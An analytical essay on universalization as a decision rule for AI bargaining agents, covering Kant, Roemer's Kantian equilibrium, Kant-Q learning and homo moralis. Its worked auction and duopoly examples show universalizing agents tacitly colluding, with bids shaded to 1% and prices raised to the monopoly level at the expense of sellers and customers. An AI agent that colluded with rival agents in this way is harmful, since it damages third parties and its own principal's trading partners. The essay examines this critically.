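# "What If Everyone Did This?": Whose Behaviour an AI Agent Should Imagine Universalized

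## The "what if everyone did this?" test and the question of who "everyone" is

Universalization means judging an action by what would happen if a whole group did the same. Most people know it as a reproach. When someone picks flowers in a public park or stays home on election day, someone else asks, "What if everyone did that?" The person complaining usually knows that the single act does almost no damage, but objects to what would happen if many people did it. Moral philosophers have built theories on this reasoning, psychologists have measured how often people use it, and economists and computer scientists have turned it into a rule that software can follow.

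The rule is incomplete until we specify who "everyone" is. This group, whose behaviour one imagines changing along with one's own, is the reference population. The choice of group hardly matters in the park, where any visitor could pick the flowers and every visitor would miss them, but it matters a good deal in a market. A bidder at an auction who asks what would happen if everyone bid low could mean all the bidders, everybody with a stake in the sale (including the seller), or only the bidders who reason as it does, and the answers differ.

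Choosing that population matters in practice when AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, bid, sell and bargain for people. Each agent acts for an owner, a person or firm that economists and lawyers call the "principal". An agent that is generous when its rivals are not leaves its owner worse off, but if all the agents on one side of a market are generous only to each other, they harm people on the other side.

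### Kant's test and the everyday one

The test's philosophical source is Immanuel Kant, who held in 1785 that one should act only on a maxim, the personal policy behind an act, that one can at the same time will to be a universal law. His best-known illustration is a borrower who promises to repay a loan with no intention of doing so. If everyone short of money made such promises, no lender would believe them, and the borrower's plan could not work even in imagination. Kant was looking for this kind of contradiction, in which the plan defeats itself. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fundamental principles* recounts, he insisted that nobody's happiness, desires or consent should enter the derivation, and he denied that his principle was a version of the golden rule.

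Most later users of the test have dropped that restriction and compare only outcomes. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, calls the connection between the economists' "Kantian" models and Kant's own ideas "quite loose", which seems right. This looseness creates a problem, because anyone who judges by outcomes has to specify whose outcomes count, a question that Kant's version did not raise in the same form.

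The main experimental evidence that ordinary people reason this way comes from *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020). Its experiments use what the researchers call threshold problems, in which an action harms no one if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. Overfishing is the standard case. Levine and colleagues chose these problems because rival theories of moral judgment have trouble with them. The first fisherman to use a more powerful hook harms no one and breaks no rule, so someone who considers only actual harm or existing rules should find his action acceptable. Armed robbery would be a useless test because each robbery does harm on its own, so people can see that it is wrong without imagining many others doing the same.

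They also repaired the slogan. Taken literally, "what if everyone did that?" makes it wrong to be a dentist, since a society of nothing but dentists would collapse. Levine and colleagues therefore proposed that people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the thing. Most people feel free to become dentists already and have no wish to. What counts is the number of "interested parties", those who would act if they felt no moral constraint. In the formal model a person compares two imagined worlds, one in which nobody acts and one in which all the interested parties do:

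P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp[τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β])

Here U(n) is the total welfare when n people act, and nᵢ is the number of interested parties. The parameter τ sets how strongly the difference between the two worlds affects the judgment, and β is a general bias towards permitting or forbidding.

In the first study, participants read short stories about wrongdoing and marked which explanations of why the act was wrong they found convincing. For threshold problems, 77% of responses endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", 32% endorsed an explanation based on unfairness, 20% one based on harm, and 9% one based on the chance to have helped more people.

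It is easy to agree with an explanation, so the next study asked participants to judge whether an act was acceptable. Twenty vacationers fish in a lake. A new hook becomes available, and the fish population survives if fewer than three people use it and collapses if more than seven do. One of the vacationers, John, wants to use it and knows that none of the others will. In one version, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook, but each has decided against it. John's act has the same effects in both versions, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and 44% in the second. A follow-up tested whether participants were just inferring a local norm from the others' decision to abstain. It kept the abstainers and varied whether the fish could run out. When there was no danger of collapse, 93% approved, compared with 51%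 when there was.

Fewer people reason this way than the headline result suggests. When Levine and colleagues showed each participant the same story with six different numbers of interested parties, 55% called John's act acceptable every time and 18% called it unacceptable every time. Only the remaining 27% varied their answers, and their acceptance dropped where the model predicted, when the number of interested parties became large enough to destroy the fishery. Levine and colleagues had also excluded half of the study's 700 recruits for failing control questions. The exclusions are defensible, because someone who does not believe that the neighbours will abstain is judging a different case, but they leave a selected sample. A further experiment with children aged 4 to 11 found a weaker sign of this reasoning. Most of the children who heard two stories gave the same answer to both. Of those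 who switched, 26 switched in the predicted direction and 11 in the other.

So some people universalize some of the time, in cases chosen to elicit it. That is enough to take the test seriously as part of human moral thinking, but hardly enough to treat it as the public's settled view of how an agent should behave in a market, especially since none of the stories involved a buyer and a seller.

### Whose conduct, which act, whose welfare

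Anyone who applies the test decides, usually without noticing, whose conduct to imagine changing, what counts as doing the same thing, and whose welfare to count in the result.

The group's wording has varied on whose conduct to imagine. In the 2020 paper, everyone feels free to act and the interested parties then do so. *What if everybody did that?*, a conference abstract by Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, described the imagined group as all people "similarly situated" to the actor. At the lake, both phrases refer to the same vacationers. At an auction, "similarly situated" refers to the other bidders and excludes the seller, who does not bid. This same-role population consists of everyone in the agent's position. The alternative, the every-party population, includes everyone the transaction affects, on both sides of the market. Levine told MIT News that universalizing seems to be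 a way to work out which actions are "sustainable in my community". How that applies to a buyer depends largely on whether its community includes the people it buys from.

What counts as the same act is hard to define. Levine and colleagues note that if John uses the hook on July 17, the rule to universalize could be that everybody may use the hook, that everybody named John may, or that everybody may on July 17. The last two are silly, but the bare test does not exclude them. The choice can also matter between sensible readings, as in a puzzle that Istrate takes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people may each send in their name for a prize, and somebody wins only if exactly one name arrives. If "the same" means the same act, the test is useless, because nobody wins whether everyone sends or no one does. If it means the same policy, each can send with probability 1/20,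 which gives each person about a 1.9% chance of winning and the group about a 38% chance that somebody wins. The problem is worse for a buyer and a seller, who do not have the same moves. A likeness relation is a rule that fills this gap by stating which actions count as "the same" for players in different positions.

There is some direct evidence on whose welfare people consider. In one variant, John runs a tour boat and considers using a new motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. His own business would not suffer. About 71% of participants approved when the fishermen had no interest in the oil, and about 42% approved when they did. If participants cared only about whether the universalized act would hurt the actor, they should have approved in both cases, so they counted the fishermen's losses as well as John's. But the fishermen who would lose their catch were also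 the people imagined using the oil. The experiment contains no outsiders, meaning people whom the outcome affects but who are not among those imagined to act alike, such as a seller facing a row of bidders.

These questions can be answered separately. For example, we can imagine only the bidders changing their behaviour and still count the effects on the seller. Much of the disagreement about universalizing agents comes from assuming that an answer to one question settles the others.

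### An auction with three bidders

Economists usually predict behaviour in such settings with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In Istrate's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook case, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with 1. A player who instead picks the action it would most want both players to take will cooperate. That action is the game's simple Kantian equilibrium, a concept defined for symmetric games, where every player faces the same situation.

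The prisoner's dilemma makes universalization look better than it is, because the two players are the only people affected. An auction also affects the seller. Suppose three bidders compete for one item in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where each submits a single hidden bid and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Each bidder knows its own value for the item but not the others' values, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. There is no reserve price, so the seller must accept the highest bid, however low. The numbers that follow are our own calculation.

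In equilibrium each bidder offers two thirds of its value. If the two rivals do this, a bidder with value v who offers b beats them when both their values lie below 3b/2, which happens with probability (3b/2)². Its expected gain is (v − b)(9b²/4), which is largest at b = 2v/3. So a bidder who expects the others to offer two thirds of their values does best by doing the same. The highest of the three values averages 0.75, so the seller receives 0.50 on average and the bidders keep 0.25 between them, or about 0.083 each.

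Now suppose each bidder asks what share of its value it would want all three to bid. If all bid a share s, each expects to gain (1 − s)/4, which grows as s shrinks, so each would want everyone to bid as little as possible above zero. (If all bid exactly zero, they tie and the item goes to a random bidder, who on average values it less than the highest-value bidder does.) The table uses a share of 1% and also shows the case in which only one of the three bidders universalizes.

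| What the bidders do | Seller's revenue | Gain per bidder | Bidders' gain together | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bid two thirds of their value | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| All bid 1% of their value | 0.008 | 0.248 | 0.742 | 0.750 |
| One bids 1%, its two rivals bid two thirds | 0.444 | about 0 for the low bidder, 0.111 for each rival | 0.222 | 0.667 |

Total surplus, the combined gains of buyers and sellers, is the same in the first two rows because the bidder who values the item most wins both times. The bidders' extra 0.49 therefore comes out of the seller's revenue. Each bidder got there by asking what sounds like a moral question, but an economist would call the pattern collusion, which means that competitors keep bids below (or prices above) the competitive level, whether by agreement or tacitly.

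Counting the seller's gains does not automatically fix this. A judge who imagines only the bidders changing, but adds up everybody's gains, finds a total of 0.75 either way and has no objection. Condemning the low bids requires a further reason, which could be a concern for how the surplus is divided, a rule against rigging, or the thought that a seller who expects to receive 0.008 will stop holding auctions. The example, with its fixed supply and no reserve price, leaves out that last possibility.

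The likeness relation also matters here. If "the same" meant the same sum of money instead of the same share of value, all three bids would tie and the item would go to a random bidder. Total surplus would fall to 0.50, so the bidders would be destroying value as well as taking it.

As the table's last row shows, a lone agent that shades its bid this far almost never wins, so its owner loses the whole expected gain of 0.083. The seller also loses 0.056 on average, and only the two rivals benefit, gaining 0.028 each. Philosophers call this problem partial compliance. A policy that works well when everyone follows it can do harm when only some do, as with a pacifist among aggressors.

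The low bids would also be unstable on their own. If two bidders offer 1% of their value, the third can bid slightly over 0.01, win every time, and gain an average of about 0.49 instead of 0.25 if it also bid 1%. Something has to prevent this, such as an agreement, a threat of retaliation, or the fact that all three really do reason in the same way.

### Why designers of AI agents face the question

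That last possibility is relevant to AI. Critics have long complained that universalizing agents behave as if their choice could bring about everyone else's. Istrate cites two of the labels for this, Jon Elster's "magical thinking" and Robert Frank's "voodoo causation", and replies that he is only describing something people do. That is a fair defence of a theory of human behaviour, but it is less useful to an engineer, who needs a reason to build the habit into a machine.

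Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) offer such a reason in *Kant-Q*. Two AI agents can share the same source code, so the premise "whatever I conclude, the other will conclude" can be literally true of them, whereas two people who reason alike do so by luck or upbringing. Their algorithm is a version of Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which an agent keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation. A Kant-Q agent updates its table only after rounds in which every agent happened to take the same action. It therefore learns how valuable each action is when everyone takes it, and comes to choose the action with the highest value. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that in symmetric games the agents' tables converge on the same values, and that the policy those values favour is a simple Kantian equilibrium. In simulations that included GovSim, where agents share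 a fishery, groups of up to 200 agents learned to cooperate and did better than the comparison algorithms.

From this, Bharadwaj and colleagues recommend "universalization as a design principle for cooperative AI-AI interaction". They suggest that such agents could act as proxies for large numbers of humans, and they concede that the method is vulnerable to defection. A further limit is that their fairness guarantee, equal payoffs for every agent, would not protect the seller in the auction. They define a game as symmetric when swapping the players merely swaps the payoffs. The auction is symmetric among the three bidders before they learn their values, but the seller is not a player.

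At least one AI developer has published guidance that includes a similar test. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's 2026 account of the values it wants its Claude models to have, recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. Anthropic reasons that because so many people with different aims write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". On this view, Claude can probably answer a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, since most of the thousand will be curious or worried about safety. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million means harm.

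The exercise multiplies Claude's reply across many conversations, and Claude models really do answer all those people. Claude doesn't have to guess what rival agents will do. A bidding agent could treat its bid as a policy and still have to decide whether the policy also covers the other bidders, which perhaps run on another company's model. Zvi, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, points out that Claude's constitution doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory, the proposal that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Under that theory, the answer would depend on whether the other bidders are, in effect, computing the same function.

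There are four competing views about whom an AI agent should count as "everyone". The first is that it should imagine everyone in its own role acting as it does, so a bidder thinks of all bidders and a seller of all sellers. The second is that it should imagine every party to the deal doing so, using some standard of similarity to decide which seller's conduct matches a buyer's. The third is that it should include only agents whose choices are tied to its own, such as copies of the same program, and take everybody else's behaviour as given. The fourth is that it should bargain for its owner like any other representative and universalize only the rules under which all of them bargain.

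## First view: imagine everyone in the same role

The first view imagines everyone in the same role acting the same way, while the people on the other side of the deal carry on as before. John Roemer, a Yale economist, built his theory of cooperation on this same-role population, and Bharadwaj and colleagues took their definitions from him.

### The case for staying within one role

People in the same role have the same options, so "the same action" has a fairly clear meaning. Three bidders may still have to decide whether it means bidding the same sum or the same share of the item's value. But all three can do either, whereas no bidder can do what a seller does.

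The agent also needs little information. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017) note in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer’s theory of cooperation* that it needs to know only its own payoffs and that everyone else can take the same actions it can. A Nash player usually has to predict what its rivals will do, so it also needs to know their payoffs, which real competitors tend to keep secret.

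The agent also doesn't have to compare one person's welfare with another's. *How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer, 2015) distinguishes cooperation from altruism with the example of two people who build a house together. Each helps because neither can build it alone, and neither has to care whether the other has a roof. This suits an agent that works for an owner. An altruistic agent would have to decide how to weigh a rival's dollar against its owner's, and few owners would delegate that decision. A universalizing agent picks the action that would be best for its owner if everyone in its role took it. If the rivals' situations are the same as its owner's, their agents pick that action too, and every owner gets the same payoff.

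The equality comes from the symmetry of the situation, not from the test. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre describe a game in which mutual cooperation pays one player €10 and the other €1,000, while mutual defection pays each €6. Both players would still cooperate on Kantian grounds, since each gets more than €6, but it would be odd to call the result fair.

They also have some evidence that people reason this way. Twenty students chose between a circle and a square, with payments that depended on the temperature in Istanbul. The square paid €5 more whatever the temperature, and all twenty chose it. In another treatment, the same payments depended on an anonymous partner's choice instead, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. Of 46 participants, 13 chose the circle, the cooperative option. When the experimenters assured participants that their partner had chosen the circle, 49% chose it too.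 Asked to pick their reasons from a list, cooperators most often chose "our joint earnings are higher", and next most often that it was the choice they would like everybody to make. In a symmetric game these two reasons usually recommend the same act, so we can't tell from the choices alone which one people acted on. Mutual cooperation also cost the experimenters €20 a pair instead of €12, but they were outside the game and none of the listed reasons mentioned them.

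### Roemer's efficiency theorem

Roemer (2018), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, gives the formal definition. Every player picks a number from the same range, such as hours of fishing. A simple Kantian equilibrium is an action E* such that, for every player i and every alternative E,

Vᵢ(E*, E*, …, E*) ≥ Vᵢ(E, E, …, E)

where Vᵢ is player i's payoff. A Nash player holds the others' actions fixed and varies only its own. A Kantian player varies everyone's together. In a symmetric game all the players are maximizing the same function, so they agree on E*. If they differ, one fisher may want everybody to fish for ten hours and another may prefer six, and usually no single action satisfies both (Roemer has separate rules for unequal players).

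Roemer's main result concerns strictly monotone games, in which each player's payoff either always rises or always falls as the others increase their actions. For example, I gain when you contribute more to a shared project and lose when you fish more in a common lake. Roemer proves that a simple Kantian equilibrium of such a game is Pareto efficient, which means that no other set of actions would make one player better off without making another worse off. Nash equilibria of these games are generally inefficient, because people contribute too little or fish too much.

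To prove this for the fishing case, suppose that some other set of actions is at least as good for everyone as E* and better for someone. If all those actions are equal, the definition of E* rules this out. If they are unequal, let Eⱼ be the hours fished by the player who fishes least. If everyone else cut back to Eⱼ hours, that player would do better still, because the others would be fishing less. That player would therefore prefer everyone fishing Eⱼ hours to everyone fishing E*, which contradicts the definition of E*.

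The theorem can fail when payoffs do not move in one direction. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre give the example of two people who can each hunt or gather. A balanced meal requires one of each, but a player who considers only common actions never considers that combination. If each gets 10 when both choose the first task, 6 when both choose the second, and 100 when they split up, the simple Kantian equilibrium gives each of them 10. Letting both randomize with the same probability raises this to about 54 on our calculation, still far below 100. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre point out that Kant wrote about maxims, not actions, and that the maxim "do the opposite of what your partner does" would solve the problem.

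Randomizing can matter in a prisoner's dilemma too. Suppose each player gets 0 if both cooperate and −0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets −0.5. Under Roemer's formula for games of this type, each player cooperates with probability 0.64. Each then has an expected payoff of about 0.09, slightly more than the 0 from cooperating for certain, because a lone defector gains more than the cooperator loses. So even in the textbook case, the answer to "what would I want everyone to do?" need not be "always cooperate".

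For the lake Roemer proves something stronger than the general theorem. Suppose n identical fishers each work E hours, the lake yields G(nE) fish in total, and each extra hour adds fewer fish than the one before. Everyone keeps their own catch. A Kantian fisher chooses E to maximize

u(G(nE)/n, E)

where u is satisfaction from fish and leisure. Her best choice is to stop where one more hour's work would be worth exactly G′(nE) fish to her, which is the amount that an extra hour adds to the whole lake's catch. A Nash fisher goes on for longer, because part of what she catches in an extra hour would otherwise have ended up in her neighbours' nets, and she ignores their loss.

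Roemer's general theorem shows that E* is efficient in the sense that players cannot improve on it within the rules of the game, under which each keeps their own catch. The lake result also rules out improvements from dividing the fish differently. Both results consider outcomes only for the players, which is harmless in Roemer's lake economy because everybody there fishes and eats fish, and nobody buys any.

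### How Kant-Q finds the common action

Players who know the game can calculate E*. The Kant-Q agents of Bharadwaj and colleagues have to learn it from the rounds in which all of them happened to act alike. Each agent sees the current state (the stock of fish, say), its own reward and a "match bit", which is 1 if the round was one of these and 0 otherwise. After a matched round, the agent revises the entry in its table for the action a that everyone took in state s:

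new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ that everyone might take there. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The step size α shrinks as the entry receives more updates.

Discarding the unmatched rounds solves an old problem for ordinary Q-learners that share an environment, which is that the reward each can expect for an action changes as the others learn. In a matched round, the expected reward for a is always what an agent gets when everyone does a, whatever the others are learning. Each agent is therefore solving what is in effect a single-agent problem, where the available actions are of the form "everyone does a". This lets Bharadwaj and colleagues use the standard convergence proofs for single-agent Q-learning, provided matches on every action keep occurring. The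 same reasoning shows that every symmetric game of this kind has a simple Kantian equilibrium in which no agent randomizes. But if two actions are exactly tied for best when everyone takes them, the agents may go on choosing differently forever.

Their other guarantees are narrower. They adopt Roemer's efficiency theorem but claim efficiency only against other actions played without randomizing. They also prove that each agent gets strictly more than the minimum the others could force on it. This proof assumes that the payoff from everyone taking the same action either keeps rising or keeps falling along the whole scale of actions, so the best common action is at one end. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, but the fishery does not, because everyone gets nothing if nobody asks for any fish.

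The experiments also show how much the method depends on getting matches. In the fishery, each agent asks for one of eight catch sizes. With five agents, each exploring at random half the time, the chance that all five try a given action that none of them currently favours is (0.5/8)⁵, or about one in a million, and training lasted only a million steps. These agents did not learn the equilibrium, and the lake lasted an average of 5.4 months out of a possible 12. With 200 agents, it collapsed in the first month.

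The successful method was "shared exploration", in which the agents agree on a common random seed before training so that they all try the same randomly chosen action at every step. With this method, groups of 5 and groups of 200 both kept the lake going for the full 12 months, and every agent got 120 tons. Ordinary Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month. The next-best method, in which each agent learns from the group's average reward, came close with five agents at its best setting, averaging 113 tons per agent, but the agents' shares were unequal.

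A fleet of agents with one owner can easily agree on a seed. But if the agents of rival firms arranged in advance to try the same prices at the same times, a competition authority would probably investigate.

### Two sellers and their customers

To see what the view implies in a market, it helps to have a model in which an agent can universalize to a greater or lesser degree. Homo moralis, which the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced in 2013, is such a model. For two players its utility is

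U(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the agent's own payoff when it does x and the other player does y. The weight κ (kappa) runs from 0 to 1. At κ = 0 the agent is purely selfish, and at κ = 1 it cares only about what it would get if the other player acted as it does. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained a language model towards this utility, though in their pricing test it charged less than its selfish counterpart, the opposite of what the formula implies for sellers.

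Suppose the players are two identical firms choosing prices. Write π₁ for the change in a firm's profit when it raises its own price slightly, and π₂ for the change when its rival does. A small increase in the firm's own price x changes its utility by

(1 − κ)·π₁(x, y) + κ·[π₁(x, x) + π₂(x, x)]

and the firm stops raising its price when this is zero. If both firms have the same κ, they end up at the same price p. The two terms in π₁ then combine, which leaves

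π₁(p, p) + κ·π₂(p, p) = 0

In words, the firm's marginal profit from raising its own price, plus κ times the effect of the rival's price on the firm's profit (π₂), equals zero. A selfish firm stops raising its price when its marginal profit is zero. When the rival raises its price, some of the rival's customers switch to the firm, so π₂ is positive. A firm with a positive κ therefore raises its price past that point, because it counts the customers it would gain if the rival raised its price too.

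Economists often use a logit duopoly for exercises like this. The model spreads buyers smoothly between two similar products according to price, instead of sending them all to the cheaper one. Imagine 100 potential customers, each of whom buys one unit from firm 1, buys one from firm 2, or buys nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, and firm i sells

qᵢ = 100·e^(8−4pᵢ) / (1 + e^(8−4p₁) + e^(8−4p₂))

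At a common price p, let s be the fraction of the 100 customers who buy from each firm. Then π₁ = 100s·[1 − 4(p − 1)(1 − s)] and π₂ = 400(p − 1)s². Putting these into the condition gives

p = 1 + 1/(4·[1 − (1 + κ)s])

Since s depends on p, we solved this numerically. Consumer surplus, the customers' gain over buying nothing, is 25·ln(1 + 2e^(8−4p)) when both firms charge the same price p. We calculated all the figures in the table ourselves and added the top row, which shows the case where both firms sell at cost.

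| Sellers | Price | Units sold | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at cost | 1.000 | 99.1 | 0 | 117.6 | 117.6 |
| κ = 0 (selfish) | 1.473 | 94.3 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| κ = 0.5 | 1.711 | 86.4 | 61.4 | 49.9 | 111.3 |
| κ = 1 (fully Kantian) | 1.925 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

At κ = 1 the firms charge the monopoly price, the one that a single owner of both would choose. This is because each firm maximizes π(p, p), which is half of the joint profit. Compared with selfish pricing, the firms gain 22.9 and their customers lose 38.8. The 15.9 difference is lost to everyone, because 21 people who would have bought at the lower price no longer buy. Universalization therefore destroys value here as well as moving money, whereas low bids in the three-bidder auction only moved money from the seller to the bidders.

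All of this is consistent with Roemer's theorem. As long as a firm charges more than its cost, its profit rises whenever its rival raises its price, so the pricing game is strictly monotone and the theorem applies. It correctly implies that at 1.925 neither firm can do better without the other doing worse. The customers are not players, so their losses don't affect this result. Kant-Q's convergence theorem applies too. If the firms chose from a list of prices and ran the algorithm with enough matched rounds, they would learn the listed price with the highest common profit.

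This case closely resembles the standard cooperation problems. If each firm can charge only 1.473 or 1.925, they earn 33.7 each when both charge the high price and 22.3 each when both charge the low one. A firm that undercuts alone earns 36.8 and leaves the other with 11.8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agent that sees only the sellers' payoffs would treat the high price as the cooperative choice.

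### Firms in Roemer's own theory

In Roemer's model of market socialism, only workers universalize, and only when they decide how much to work. Firms still maximize profit, taking prices as given, and households shop in the ordinary way. Roemer sums up his market models in *How we cooperate*: "there is Kantian optimization in one market, while the other markets are traditional".

Roemer's best-known market application depends on this restriction. Suppose the government taxes income at rate t and shares out the revenue equally. A selfish worker sees that an extra day at wage w brings in only (1 − t)w, and works less than is efficient. A Kantian worker imagines everybody working the extra day, which would raise their own share of the revenue by tw, exactly what the tax took. The extra day is then worth the full wage, so the tax doesn't discourage work, and Roemer concludes that a society could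 redistribute as much as it liked without losing efficiency. But this assumes that firms take prices as given and so hire until the last hour of work produces goods worth the wage. If firms used sellers' agents of the kind described above, which universalize among themselves and raise prices together, that assumption would fail.

He is less cautious about workers. In his strike example, each worker chooses a probability of striking. If the workers have the same preferences, the Kantian choice is the probability that would give each of them the highest expected income if all used it, and in his model this is often 1. The employer is not a player. Like the firms in the duopoly, the workers are sellers acting together to get a better price from a buyer, in this case for their labour. Many people approve of strikes and disapprove of price-fixing, and they may have good reasons, such as the weaker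 bargaining position of a single worker. The same-role test doesn't provide those reasons, because it gives the same kind of answer in both cases.

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre come near the problem when they remark, in describing ordinary competition, that oligopolists, the few firms that dominate a market, could increase their profits if they "managed to implicitly or explicitly collude". They don't discuss this further, yet one of their requirements for a theory of cooperation is that it pick out "socially efficient" outcomes. For a lake that feeds only its fishers, what is efficient for the players is also efficient for society, but for oligopolists the two differ.

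A few economists have nevertheless studied Kantian firms. Long (2016), in *Kant-Nash Equilibria in a Quantity-Setting Oligopoly*, models a market that includes both Kantian firms and firms that follow their own interest. Donduran and Ünveren (2021), in *A Kantian Analysis of Pricing and R & D*, compare Kantian firms with a cartel and ask whether cooperation between firms might encourage innovation. In their model, two firms invest in research that may give either of them a cheaper way to make the same product, then set prices.

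Kantian pricing is similar to cartel pricing here. Donduran and Ünveren's equations imply that if both firms find the cheaper method and price in the Kantian way, each earns half the monopoly profit. If only one finds it, that firm keeps the whole monopoly profit, which a cartel would presumably share. That difference probably explains the result of their main comparison, that Kantian pricing leads to at least as much research as cartel pricing when firms cannot benefit from each other's discoveries, but to no more, and possibly less, when discoveries pass freely between them.

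This is about the best case anyone has made that Kantian sellers can be good for customers. The model assumes that the new method is so much cheaper that even a monopolist using it would charge less than the old cost of production, so customers gain from a discovery however sellers then set prices. Of the arrangements that Donduran and Ünveren studied, only Kantian pricing combined with competitive research can produce more research than the social optimum, and all the others produce too little. But research beyond the optimum is also wasteful, and the comparison is between amounts of research, not the prices customers pay. In a market like the logit duopoly, where costs don't change, customers pay the higher price without gaining from a discovery.

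A defender of the first view could keep the same-role population and count the customers' gains when judging the result. Each seller would then ask which common price is best for everyone affected. In the duopoly that price is 1, the cost of production, where total surplus peaks at 117.6 and both owners earn nothing. But the agent would have to add its owner's dollars to the customers', a comparison the view was supposed to avoid. A milder rule would let sellers choose any common price that leaves customers no worse off than competition does. Because the sellers' profit rises as the common price goes from 1.473 to 1.925, they would choose the highest price the rule allowed, which is 1.473, the same price selfish firms reach without universalizing.

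## Second view: imagine every party to the deal

The second view uses the every-party population, so an agent considering a price imagines both its rivals and its customers following the same principle.

People value universalization mainly because it seems impartial, since it stops a person from making an exception for themselves. A test that covers every seller but no buyers does this for each seller, but still lets sellers as a group favour themselves at buyers' expense. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) call their fully Kantian agent "more moral" because it acts on a general principle that doesn't depend on who the actor is. If that is the attraction, it is hard to see why the principle should depend on whether the actor is buying or selling.

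A buyer in one deal is also often a seller in another. A steelmaker, for example, buys from mines and sells to carmakers. With software the overlap can be more literal, because both sides may use the same bargaining program, supplied by one company. *Universalization and altruism* (Laslier, 2021) describes a biological parallel, that an animal's genes guide its behaviour in whichever role it lands, so a man's genotype contains what he would do if he were a woman. Likewise, the program's designer has to write instructions for both roles.

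A buyer doesn't charge anything, so the agent needs a likeness relation, which is a rule for which of the buyer's actions corresponds to charging $60. Economists disagree about what that rule should be.

### Choosing a plan for both roles

Alger and Weibull let chance assign the roles. Before learning its role, each player writes a plan that covers both, such as "if I sell, I ask for $60, and if I buy, I pay up to $60". Two players can therefore have the same plan even though a buyer and a seller can't take the same action. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Binmore (2007) argues that all the fairness norms we use in daily life share this structure. That is a strong claim, but it explains why "how would you like it if you were the customer?" sounds like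 a fair question.

In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, chance makes one player rich and the other poor, and the rich player may give the poor one some money. If the rich player starts with 100 and the poor one with 20, a fully Kantian player (κ = 1) gives 40, so that both end up with 60. In another example, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. With κ = 1, the only outcome is an equal split.

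Both results depend on an assumption that an extra dollar is worth less to a person who already has more. Without it, the test has much less to say about price. Rivero Wildemauwe (2023), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, models a sale in which a dollar is worth the same to everybody. Each player's plan consists of a price to ask as a seller and a maximum to pay as a buyer. If the item costs the seller r and is worth v to the buyer, a player who imagines trading with someone on the same plan expects

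½(p − r) + ½(v − p) = ½(v − r)

provided that the asking price p is no higher than the player's own maximum. The price cancels out. What the player would lose as a buyer by raising p, it would gain as a seller.

Suppose the cost is 20 and the value is 100. Two selfish players can get stuck with an asking price of 110 and a maximum of 10, because neither gains by changing only its own number. Rivero Wildemauwe proves that any κ strictly between 0 and 1 rules this out, because a player whose asking price exceeds its own maximum would refuse to deal with itself. Trade then always happens, but the price can be anything from 20 to 100. At κ = 1, trade can fail because a fully Kantian player ignores what the other will actually do. A seller whose asking price and maximum are both 90 may meet a buyer whose asking price and maximum are both 40.

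Role-swapping does better against hidden defects, where a sale can destroy value. In our example, a good item costs its seller 50 and is worth 80 to a buyer, while a defective one costs its seller 20 and is worth 10, and only the seller knows which is which. At a price of 50, the seller of a defective item gains 30. Someone imagining both roles sees a combined loss of 10, because the item costs the seller 20 and is worth only 10 to the buyer. The seller doesn't sell if 10κ is at least 30(1 − κ), which means κ must be at least 0.75. In Rivero Wildemauwe's model, it then becomes possible that only good items are sold, provided that at least half the items are good.

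Some evidence suggests that people respond to this kind of reminder. In Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe's *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?* (2025), participants could make money at a larger or smaller cost to a stranger, and half the decisions were described as selling a defective good. Every participant was equally likely to be the seller or the buyer, but the instructions mentioned this for only some decisions, and participants chose the selfish option less often when reminded of it. Describing the choice as a sale made people more selfish. The researchers estimate that this was because participants cared less about the other person, while their Kantian concern stayed about the same. The reminder may also work in other ways, such as by making people think about fairness in general. And these participants really could have ended up as the buyer, whereas an AI agent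 that sets a supermarket's prices will never be a customer there.

Laslier's paper shows what the veil does to the theory. Suppose a player considers changing only the part of its plan that applies in role 1. Half the time it will hold that role, and its actual payoff there has weight 1 − κ. In the imagined case where both follow the plan, it might hold either role, so the payoffs of both roles have weight κ. Adding these up, and dropping the terms that the change doesn't affect, leaves

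½(u₁ + κ·u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs in the two roles. This is the utility of an altruist who gives the other player's payoff a weight of κ. At κ = 1 it is the plain sum of the two. So a test that was supposed to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's ends up doing exactly that once the people hold different roles.

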